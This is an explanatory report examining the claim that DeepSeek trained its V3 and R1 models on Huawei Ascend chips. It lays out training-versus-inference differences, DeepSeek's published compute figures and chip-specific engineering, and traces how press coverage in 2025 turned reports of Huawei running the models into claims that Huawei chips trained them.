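# The claim that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Huawei Ascend chips

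## What was claimed, and how does training a model differ from running it?

In early 2025 some people came to believe that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained its language models V3 and R1 on Ascend chips, which are AI processors from the Chinese company Huawei, but the evidence suggests otherwise. In its own papers, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reports using the H800, a chip that the American firm Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Ascend chips did run the finished models, which is a different and easier task than training them. Loose wording led people to confuse the two. For example, Tan (2025), in *DeepSeek AI is powered by Huawei’s 910C chipsets*, described Huawei's 910C chip as the "brains" of R1, which could mean either that the chip trained the model or that it ran it.

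That answer covers only V3 and R1. Huawei hardware plays a larger part in DeepSeek's 2026 models, and in November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

### DeepSeek and its downloadable models

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, also founded and runs DeepSeek. The Washington think tank CSIS traces much of DeepSeek's engineering skill to High-Flyer, since firms that trade at high speed build their own data centres and tune them painstakingly. According to its report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022,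 a number only four other companies in China could match.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3-Base, the version of V3 produced by the first stage of training. V3 and R1 therefore share that first stage and the chips it ran on.

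Both models have open weights, which means anyone can download them. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, and V3 has 671 billion of them. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and described the release as "fully open-source". It also included six distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) disputes the "fully open-source" label because DeepSeek did not release the training data.

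A cloud company with enough chips can download the model's weights, convert them to a format its hardware handles, and sell access to the model without DeepSeek's involvement. DeepSeek's instructions for V3 list software for running the model on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The list is not evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on AMD's chips or Huawei's Ascend chips.

### From text to model to answer

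Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage. What goes in is text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and a set of parameters that start as random numbers. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. For most of the run, the chips worked through 15,360 passages at a time, each about 4,000 tokens long, and did the following with each batch:

1. In the forward pass, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, at every position in the text.
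2. A formula compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next. The result, the loss, is high when the model gave the right token a low probability.
3. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the model's layers and compute the gradient, which tells for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
4. An optimizer, the rule for making updates, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

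The process then repeats with the next batch. Dividing DeepSeek's token count by its batch sizes gives roughly 240,000 rounds. The result is V3-Base, a model that is good at continuing text and is stored as a file of 671 billion numbers.

Post-training starts from that file and changes the numbers again, using far less data. The model stays the same size. One method is fine-tuning, which repeats the procedure above on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is updated to favour those that score well. According to the R1 paper, each step of DeepSeek's first reinforcement-learning runs used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. For mathematics, a program checked the final result. DeepSeek then compared each answer's score with the average for its group of 16, divided the difference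 by the group's standard deviation, and adjusted the parameters to make the above-average answers more likely. R1 itself was fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples, then went through a round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning.

Inference is running the finished model to answer users. The chips use the model's parameters to process a user's prompt, then generate the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next. They run only the forward pass and compute no loss or gradients, so the parameters stay the same however many conversations the model has.

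Reinforcement learning involves both training and inference. It counts as training because it changes the parameters, but the model first has to write trial answers, which is inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time writing these answers. A company could therefore do much of a model's post-training on chips that would struggle with its pre-training, and truthfully report that those chips had "trained" the model. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter models on Ascend 910C chips*, Tom's Hardware similarly notes, about a 2026 project, that success at post-training does not demonstrate that a chip can pre-train a leading model from scratch.

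### Why training is harder on a cluster

Models of V3's size need many chips for either job. The difference lies in how tightly those chips depend on one another.

In training, each update to the model uses the whole batch. Each chip computes its share of the gradients, and the chips must combine those shares before any of them can start the next step. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that a single slow or failed machine can hold up thousands of others, and that saving progress and restarting after failures takes more time. Chips that work well individually can therefore make a poor training cluster if the links between them are slow or they crash often.

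V3's design adds to the traffic. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters sit in blocks called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for each token. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between servers to reach their experts and come back. Its engineers found that the chips would spend about as much time on communication as on arithmetic if they did nothing about it, so they wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, to overlap the two.

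Inference also requires chips to exchange data, but only with others that hold part of the same copy of the model. DeepSeek's V3 report describes a smallest unit of 32 H800s for reading prompts and one of 320 for generating answers, compared with 2,048 synchronized H800s for training. (DeepSeek's own service also ran on Nvidia hardware, and *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about a Huawei machine, gives the same account.) An operator can serve more users by adding units, and if one unit fails, the others keep running.

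Training and inference, the work of generating answers, also strain different parts of a chip. Inference on DeepSeek's servers is usually limited by how fast the chips can read from memory, while training depends much more on how fast they can do arithmetic. Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on inference. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's recent GB300 does three to five times the inference work of an Ascend chip, but eight to ten times the training work. Those figures come mostly from their own engineering model, and they concern newer chips than the ones at issue in early 2025. There is little doubt, though, that the gap is wider in training. As late as June 2026, Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference and were still struggling with training.

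### How much memory each job takes

V3 is a useful example because DeepSeek published the number formats it used. The downloadable weights are in FP8, an 8-bit format that takes one byte per number. V3 has 671 billion parameters, so a machine running it needs about 0.67 terabytes (TB) of memory for the weights, plus working space for users' conversations.

Training also needs a more precise copy of the parameters, because each update is tiny and an 8-bit number would round many of them away. DeepSeek stored these master weights and the gradients at four bytes each. Its optimizer, AdamW, also tracks two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to decide how far to move that parameter.

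| What the chips hold | Bytes per parameter | Total for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference:** FP8 weights | 1 | 0.67 TB |
| **Training:** master weights | 4 | 2.68 TB |
| **Training:** gradients | 4 | 2.68 TB |
| **Training:** first AdamW average | 2 | 1.34 TB |
| **Training:** second AdamW average | 2 | 1.34 TB |
| **Training, sum** | 12 | 8.05 TB |

Training thus takes twelve times as much memory as running the model, even though DeepSeek stored the two averages in fewer than four bytes each. At four bytes each, the total would be 10.7 TB. The table omits the FP8 working copies of the weights. It also omits the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the chips must either keep or recompute for the backward pass.

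An H800 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so nine can hold the weights for inference and 101 can hold the 8.05 TB for training. The cluster had 2,048, far more than memory alone required, because more chips finish the training sooner. At the 2.66 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reports for pre-training, 101 chips would have needed three years.

Running V3 on Huawei's hardware took more memory at first, because Huawei's engineers adapted a version in BF16, a format with two bytes per number, which doubles the size of the weights to 1.34 TB. Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance's *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend* specifies four servers with eight 64 GB chips each, or about 2 TB of memory in all. That is a modest installation for a cloud company and far smaller than a training cluster.

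### The chips and their software

This report refers to four Nvidia chips. The A100 was the company's leading AI chip until the H100 replaced it. The H800 is a version of the H100 altered for China. It computes about as fast, but its links to other chips are slower, which matters mainly in training. The H20, a later export model, computes more slowly than the H800 but has faster links. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, puts the H20's computing performance at less than a sixth of the H100's but warns that its fast memory makes it well suited to inference.

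Huawei's counterparts are the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. RAND dates the 910B to 2022 and rates it as only 1.2 times better than the original Ascend 910. The 910B has 64 GB of memory and the 910C has 128 GB. The 910C has no built-in support for FP8, the format in which DeepSeek trained V3, so operators must convert the model before running it. A widely repeated figure puts the 910C's inference performance at 60% of the H100's. This figure deserves some caution because TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* takes it from two technology sites, which took it from a Chinese outlet, which credited tests by DeepSeek's researchers.

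Nvidia and Ascend chips differ as much in software as in hardware. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a platform with a large library of ready-made routines, and Ascend chips through Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A program written for one won't run on the other without changes. In eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Models Give Chinese Chipmakers an Edge Against Nvidia*, Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, describes Chinese chip companies' software as lacking and attributes CUDA's breadth to long investment. Moving inference to CANN requires rewriting the forward pass, while moving training also requires rewriting the backward pass, the optimizer and the code for communication between thousands of chips. DeepSeek had written parts of that communication code in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips. RAND attributes DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia for V3 to the smaller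 supply, lower quality and weaker software of Chinese chips.

### The export rules

Nvidia made the H800 to sell in China under US export controls. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, which barred the A100 and the H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. Instead, Nvidia reduced the link speed of its existing designs to below the limit and left their processing power almost unchanged. According to CSIS, the government understood by December 2022 that the rules were not working as intended, but it did not close the loophole until October 2023.

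Chinese companies could legally buy H800s for about a year, and they bought many. The October 2023 rule stopped further exports but did not remove the chips already in Chinese data centres. A laboratory that had stocked up before the rule could still lawfully train on them in late 2024, when DeepSeek published V3.

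## What hardware were V3 and R1 trained on, and how strong is the evidence?

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia H800s, but outside analysts have not been able to confirm its figures directly. Still, the figures agree with one another almost exactly, and parts of V3's engineering would make no sense on a Huawei chip. Even people who accuse DeepSeek of hiding hardware say that it is hiding better Nvidia chips.

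### DeepSeek's figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, eight to a server, and splits V3's training into three stages. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Context extension, a short further round of training that raised the longest input from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000, took 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training took 5,000.

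DeepSeek published the figures for R1 later, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a version of the R1 paper that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. These hours do not include the pre-training that both models share with V3.

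| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

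DeepSeek's arithmetic is correct apart from one trivial slip. For R1-Zero, 512 chips times 198 hours is 101,376 GPU-hours, and for R1, 512 chips times 80 hours is 40,960. For V3, DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The slip is in the supplement, which gives R1's 80 hours as "about 4 days" when it is closer to three.

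Both totals assume a rental price of $2 and leave out part of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek states that V3's total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Its breakdown of the $5.6 million does include $10,000 for V3's post-training, although CSIS describes the figure as covering only the final pre-training run. The R1 total leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. High-Flyer had stocked up on A100s before the export rules, so the use of those chips isn't suspicious.

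### Engineering that fits Nvidia's chips

DeepSeek has published a large body of engineering work that fits one family of chips, which would be much harder to invent than a list of GPU-hours. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, explains how the H800's limits shaped the model.

One limit is the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server. Nvidia cut it from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Because of the cut, DeepSeek avoided training with tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the arithmetic of each layer and constantly exchange partial results.

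InfiniBand, the network between servers, is slower still. It carries about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, while NVLink carries about 160 in practice. Each layer's 256 experts are spread across eight servers, and V3 sends each token to eight experts, so a token could have to cross InfiniBand eight times. The engineers therefore designed the model to choose each token's experts from at most four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink takes it to the right chips from there.

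A rule like that would help on any cluster with slow links between servers, so it is weak evidence on its own. Other choices are specific to Nvidia. An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of circuitry that do its computing, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, for moving data. The code for this uses custom PTX instructions, which reduce interference with the other 112. The engineers disliked this arrangement, so they asked chipmakers for a separate processor to handle communication.

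The most telling detail is a workaround in V3's training that DeepSeek would not have needed on Ascend chips. DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, which in theory doubles their speed compared with a 16-bit format. Each multiplication adds up thousands of small products, and the engineers found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision while it adds. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce the error, they moved the partial sum to a different part of the chip after every 128 products and added it to a running total there at 32-bit precision. They call this a compromise and blame a hardware deficiency in Hopper, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H800, the H100 and the H20.

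The Ascend 910C could not have followed this recipe because it lacks built-in FP8 support. It supports 16-bit formats and INT8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. In *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), Huawei's cloud engineers describe V3 and R1 as "originally trained in FP8" and explain how they converted the models to INT8 while limiting the loss of accuracy. They probably took the FP8 detail from DeepSeek's report, so their description does not independently confirm it. But few companies had more to gain than Huawei from a claim that Ascend chips had trained V3, and its engineers still described the models as trained in a format that the 910C lacks.

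An Ascend cluster could in principle train a large model in 16-bit formats. But if DeepSeek had trained V3 that way, its account of FP8 training would be false, and it has publicly released its FP8 multiplication code. This is good evidence that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips rather than Huawei's, but weaker evidence that it used the H800 rather than the H100, because those two chips share most of their design.

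### Checking the hours against the chips

The reported hours also allow a rough test of speed. The calculation is original to this report, but it uses DeepSeek's inputs and a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition in the forward pass. The other four are in the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the parameters and the signals passing between layers.

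- **Total work:** 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Total time:** 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds
- **Speed per chip:** about 343 trillion operations per second

The speeds and percentages that Zhao and colleagues report imply that an H800's theoretical peak is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. V3's training therefore used about 35% of that peak, a share engineers call model FLOPs utilization.

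DeepSeek's engineers report 385 trillion operations per second, or 39%. Their number is higher because they count about 250 billion operations per token, including the comparisons the model makes between tokens, while the rule of thumb gives 222 billion. Using 250 billion in the formula gives 386 trillion, almost exactly their figure.

"Insights into DeepSeek-V3" also reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54.3 days, or 2.667 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the total DeepSeek had published five months earlier. Both papers come from DeepSeek, so the match cannot prove that either is true, but it makes it unlikely that the figures were carelessly invented.

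The table is a check on whether an Ascend chip could have done the same work in the same time. Reported figures for the 910B's peak 16-bit speed range from roughly 310 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. The 910C figures rest on the assumption that each of the two processor dies in its package is about as fast as a 910B. The last column uses a utilization of 34%, which engineers training on Ascend chips reached in 2026.

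| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Share of peak needed for 343 trillion | GPU-hours to pre-train V3 at 34% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Ascend 910B | 310–400 | 86–111% | 6.7–8.7 million |
| Ascend 910C | 620–800 (assumed) | 43–55% | 3.4–4.3 million |

The reported hours cannot simply be relabeled 910B hours. Even using the highest peak figure in the range, the chip would have had to run at 86% of its theoretical peak for 54 days. Using the lowest, it would have had to exceed its peak. These peak figures are approximate, but the required utilization is too high for that to change the conclusion.

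The arithmetic is less decisive for the 910C, which would have needed high but not absurd utilization. Timing is also weak evidence against it. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, so a 54-day run must have begun by early November. Huawei's engineers describe the 910C as a 2024 chip, so it existed, but DeepSeek would have needed about 2,000 of them working reliably as one cluster in the chip's first year.

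The calculation takes DeepSeek's reported hours and token count as given, so it can test whether the company's account is consistent but can't verify which chips it used. DeepSeek could still have trained on Ascend chips, with a larger cluster or a slower run, and misreported everything.

### Evidence from outside DeepSeek

*Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), an analysis from the University of Virginia, also could not independently confirm that DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s. But it calculated that DeepSeek's training methods would produce the reported efficiency on those chips, and it found no technical evidence that the company had evaded export controls.

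The analysts also explain that a firmer answer is hard to get because it is very difficult to work backwards from a finished model to the chips that trained it. An investigator could buy H800s, rebuild DeepSeek's code and see whether it runs as fast as the company claims, but this would be slow and expensive, and success would show only that the company's account is possible. The analysts suggest looking for indirect signs, such as a data centre's power consumption, materials and staffing.

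In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the commerce secretary that documents Nvidia had given the committee show Nvidia's technical staff helping DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. This is useful support for the claim that DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware because the documents come from the supplier.

Moolenaar's letter does not confirm the number of GPU hours. It quotes Nvidia's internal reporting that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training", but the same words appear in the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 report. His other quotation, about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", appears in the report's introduction, though Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) credits it to Nvidia. Nvidia's staff seem to have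 repeated what DeepSeek had published, and nothing in the letter suggests that they measured the hours themselves.

### The allegation about H100s

The serious dispute over V3 and R1 is about which Nvidia chips DeepSeek had, and how many. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm, wrote in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s and 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and at least 10,000 H100s. CSIS notes that SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Some Chinese news reports alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on H100s.

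The allegation is plausible. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024. DeepSeek would also have had a motive to lie because, as CSIS points out, admitting that it used H100s would have meant confessing to conduct that is illegal under US law.

The best reply comes from Ben Thompson, an industry analyst, who argues that many of DeepSeek's engineering improvements are ideal for getting the most out of chips with slow connections, such as the H800. CSIS considers this a strong sign that DeepSeek has many H800s and that H800s alone would have been enough to train a model like V3, but not proof that DeepSeek owns no other chips.

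DeepSeek and SemiAnalysis could both be correct, because their figures count different things. The 2,048 H800s are one training cluster, while the 50,000 chips are an estimate of everything that two companies own, including hardware for serving users and for the experiments that V3's total leaves out. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the deployment to just over 2,000. That would be surprising with so large a stock, though they may have meant only that one network.

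The evidence for H800s is weaker for R1 than for V3. Training R1-Zero and R1 took less than twelve days in total on 512 chips, a job many clusters could have handled. The supplement describes the reinforcement-learning software, which reuses V3's DualPipe method, but it doesn't include evidence about the chips as detailed as that for V3. The claim that R1's own stage of training used H800s rather than another Hopper chip therefore relies mostly on DeepSeek's own statement.

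None of this supports the Huawei theory. SemiAnalysis's list contains no Ascend chips, and the motive CSIS describes would not explain hiding them. A Chinese company that had trained V3 on Huawei's hardware would have had strong commercial and political reasons to announce it. Liang said in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, which would have been less of a problem if Huawei could already supply what he needed.

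## How did running R1 on Huawei chips become training on Huawei chips?

The confusion began in late January 2025, when Huawei started offering DeepSeek models on its own cloud. Over the next two weeks, people mistook small distilled models for the full R1 and other companies' services for DeepSeek's own, and some mistook running a model for training it. The last mistake was the least common in the press, where most articles named Nvidia as the maker of the training chips.

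### From Huawei's offer to "powered by Huawei"

On 27 January 2025 Huawei announced that customers could use distilled R1 models for free on ModelArts Studio, its platform for running AI models. Connatser reported in *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs* that Huawei described the offer as "Ascend-adapted" without naming the chip. Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value that same day because of DeepSeek, so any news about DeepSeek's hardware had a large audience.

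The next day Alexander Doria, who comments on language models on X, wrote that "DeepSeek has trained on Nvidia H800 but is running inference" on Huawei's new 910C. This post started the story, and it was right about the training chip. In a follow-up, Doria added that the links between 910C chips were not yet good enough for training.

Technology sites repeated the post with more confidence and less precision. Android Central's *Huawei chip is the heart that powers DeepSeek AI, claims recent leak* presented it as a claim. Tomala's *DeepSeek AI confirmed to be powered by a Huawei chip* relied on the same posts. Cyber Security News' *DeepSeek AI is Now Powering With Huawei Ascend 910C Chip* attributed the news to a DeepSeek announcement. By 30 January, Gizchina's *Why did DeepSeek switch from Nvidia chips to Huawei* (2025) was describing a change of supplier, and said the Huawei chip "will do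 most of the job".

All four sites also named the H100 as the training chip instead of the H800. Android Central did this in an article that reproduced Doria's post. Some outlets were more careful. TweakTown's *DeepSeek R1 was trained on NVIDIA H800 AI GPUs* named both the training chip and the supposed inference chip in its headline.

On 1 February Huawei's cloud unit and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up that hosts AI models, made V3 and R1 themselves available on Huawei's Ascend cloud service. According to Jiang's *Tech war*, Huawei Cloud claimed their performance matched that of DeepSeek models running on "global premium" graphics chips. SiliconFlow charged 1 yuan (about $0.13) per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens for V3, and 4 and 16 yuan for R1. Neither company said which Ascend chips it used.

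This service was real and ran the full models, so it seemed to confirm what the technology sites had been reporting. TechRadar's *Nvidia out?* said in its headline that DeepSeek "pairs with" Huawei, although Huawei's partner was SiliconFlow. Gizmochina described the new service and then added that DeepSeek "now runs inference on Huawei's Ascend 910C chip", as if the two were connected.

### Distilled models are not R1

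Doria's claim about inference probably came from a misreading of Huawei's first offer. A reader commenting on TechPowerUp's *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs* (2025) called the claim misleading. The reader pointed out that the picture used as its source covered only the distilled models, some small enough for a smartphone.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the distilled models, has about 7 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 14 GB, which fits easily on one Ascend 910B, while Huawei's engineers specified 32 chips for the full model. Running the distilled model is therefore little evidence that a company can run R1 itself.

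Other chipmakers made similar offers. TechNode's *Moore Threads deploys DeepSeek distilled model for high-performance AI inference* (2025) reported that Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese maker of graphics chips, was running that same 7-billion-parameter model on its own hardware. Neither company's offer was evidence of how DeepSeek had trained R1.

### What DeepSeek's own service ran on

Anyone could host V3 and R1, so a Huawei service running them doesn't show which chips DeepSeek used for its own app. In early February, AleksandarK wrote in *Huawei Ascend 910B Accelerators Power Cloud Infrastructure for DeepSeek R1 Inference* that DeepSeek "serves its chat app on the Huawei Ascend 910C", citing an earlier TechPowerUp report. TechPowerUp had based that report on Doria's post and presented it as a rumour.

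DeepSeek gave a different answer about a month later. *Day 6*, the last in a week of technical releases, describes the company's inference system and states that "All DeepSeek-V3/R1 inference services are served on H800 GPUs". It reports that in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, the website, the app and the paid interface for programmers together used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips, and 278 servers at the peak. The servers processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in that time.

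| Service | Operator | Models | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelArts Studio, from 27 January | Huawei | Distilled R1 | Ascend, type not given |
| Ascend cloud service, from 1 February | Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow | V3 and R1 | Ascend, type not given |
| DeepSeek's website, app and programming interface, 27–28 February | DeepSeek | V3 and R1 | H800 |

This is the company's own account, and it dates from a month after Doria's post. DeepSeek could in principle have used some 910Cs in January and stopped by the end of February. But its V3 report had already described serving the model on H800s in December 2024, so for the press claim to be true, DeepSeek would have had to switch to Huawei chips and back within about two months. DeepSeek also says that it served the models using mostly FP8 arithmetic, for which the 910C has no built-in support. The claim that DeepSeek's app ran on Huawei chips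 in early 2025 is very likely false.

The low prices that several sites attributed to Huawei's chips don't support the training claim either. AleksandarK argued that domestic chips cut costs and that DeepSeek passed the savings on to users. At the exchange rate of the time, SiliconFlow charged about $0.53 per million input tokens and $2.13 per million output tokens for R1. DeepSeek, which served R1 on Nvidia hardware, charged standard prices of $0.55 and $2.19.

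### From running to training

TechPowerUp's article of 29 January quoted Doria's post, which explicitly contrasted training with inference, but one reader still confused the two. In the comments, this reader wondered whether DeepSeek's hardware had influenced its use of Nvidia's low-level language, and found it interesting that "the training was done on Huawei's hardware". Another reader replied, "Training done on Nvidia, inference done on Huawei." The first reader then looked up the two terms and wrote, "I thought it's the same", adding that having English as a second language might have played a part.

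Other wording was less accurate. In *DeepSeek R1 Is Reportedly Running Inference On Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chips*, Zuhair began a sentence by mentioning the computing power DeepSeek had used to train R1, then added that "Huawei has played a big part in it". He explained only afterward that Huawei's part was inference, so a quick reader could easily conclude that Huawei had supplied the training chips.

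A public relations firm's review of the coverage came closer to an outright error. In *Did DeepSeek Bypass U.S. Sanctions?*, Parkin (2025) examined which chips DeepSeek had used to train its models and answered under the heading "Official Claim: Nvidia H800 & Huawei Chips". The text below the heading correctly says that DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. Its only source for the mention of Huawei is a post about inference from the technology site Wccftech. The heading therefore presents a rumour about inference as DeepSeek's official account of training.

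An AI-generated digest beside Caixin's *Boost Inference to Follow in DeepSeek’s Footsteps, AI Veteran Tells Chinese Firms* (12 February 2025) contains a similar error. It lists DeepSeek's releases as V2 "using Nvidia's H100 chips" and "V3 and R1 models with Huawei's Ascend chips". According to another part of the digest, these were the chips SiliconFlow used to serve each model, and it had moved to Ascend to save money. Because the list omits SiliconFlow, it reads as if DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with Huawei's hardware.

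None of these writers explicitly stated that Ascend chips had trained V3 or R1. The exchange on TechPowerUp proves that one reader mistakenly believed this, but doesn't show that the mistake was common. It is impossible to measure how many people came to believe it.

### Reports that made the claim easier to believe

Huawei's 910C supposedly delivers 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, which made it look like a near substitute. The number also seemed to come from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*, published by Tom's Hardware, credited tests by DeepSeek's researchers and quoted "DeepSeek's Yuchen Jin". Connatser, writing for the same site, called Jin an AI industry figure and quoted Jin's post on X, which bases the number on "developers experience". It is unclear whether DeepSeek ran the test.

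The figure is for inference, and the same sources were pessimistic about training. Jin considered reliability over long training runs a critical weakness of Chinese processors, though Connatser reports that Jin thought the 910C could also be used for training. Industry sources told CSIS that DeepSeek had evaluated Huawei's CANN software very negatively and expected Ascend chips and their software to take years to become a viable alternative. If those sources are right, it is hard to believe that DeepSeek had just trained its best model on Ascend chips.

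A rumour about V4, DeepSeek's next major model, did concern training. Doria suggested that DeepSeek might train it on 32,000 910Cs, nearly sixteen times as many chips as in the V3 cluster. Tomala doubted that Huawei could easily make so many. By 3 February Tan was reporting that DeepSeek "is considering" the plan. Even if accurate, the rumour would not have meant that V3 or R1 was trained on Huawei chips, but it associated DeepSeek with training on them while people were still learning what R1 was.

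A more elaborate rumour appeared in April, about R2, the expected successor to R1. A forum thread titled *DeepSeek R2 AI Model Rumors Begin to Swirl Online* contains a translation of what appears to be the original Chinese post, dated 25 April 2025. The poster used a pseudonym and the description "Veteran Crypto Investor Watching from Afar". According to the post, DeepSeek's training software had reached 82% utilization on clusters of Ascend 910B chips, with a combined speed of 512 petaflops (512 quadrillion operations per second), or 91% of the efficiency of an A100 cluster of the same size. The poster credited these figures to "Huawei Labs" but gave no document that anyone could check.

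The numbers are hard to believe. If the 82% is model FLOPs utilization, it is more than double what DeepSeek achieved for V3 on better hardware, which was less than 40%. At 82% of its peak, a 910B would perform at least 254 trillion operations per second. For that to be 91% of an A100's speed, the A100 would have to run at about 90% of its peak of 312 trillion, far above what large training runs achieve. The author may have meant something looser by utilization, such as the share of time the chips were busy, or may have invented the figures.

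The rumour also grew as it spread. The translated post describes training software running on Ascend chips, but doesn't state that DeepSeek trained all of R2 on them. Wccftech's *DeepSeek R2 AI Model Rumors Begin to Swirl Online* repeated the utilization figure. Ammon News' *China’s DeepSeek ups AI stakes as R2 rumours fly fast*, a story from India's *Economic Times*, reported that R2 was "100% trained" on 910Bs. TechPowerUp credited an "AI insider" on X.

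A claim about R2's cost also changed from inference to training. According to the Chinese post, R2's inference cost per token on long texts was 97.3% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. BGR reported instead that R2 was 97.3% cheaper to train than GPT-4.

On 13 August Gizmochina (2025) reported, without the earlier hedging, that DeepSeek had trained R2 entirely on 910Bs. A day later the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Ascend chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*.

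### What the claim would have meant for export controls

US controls on AI chips can slow Chinese laboratories only if those laboratories have no good substitute for Nvidia. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on Ascend chips, it would have shown that a substitute existed by late 2024. The controls would then be reducing Nvidia's sales without holding back China's best models. Chinese state media encouraged similar conclusions without making the false claim about training. CSIS quotes the state-owned outlet GlobalVision as announcing "DeepSeek and Huawei join forces!" and saying that breaking through US restrictions was "not impossible".

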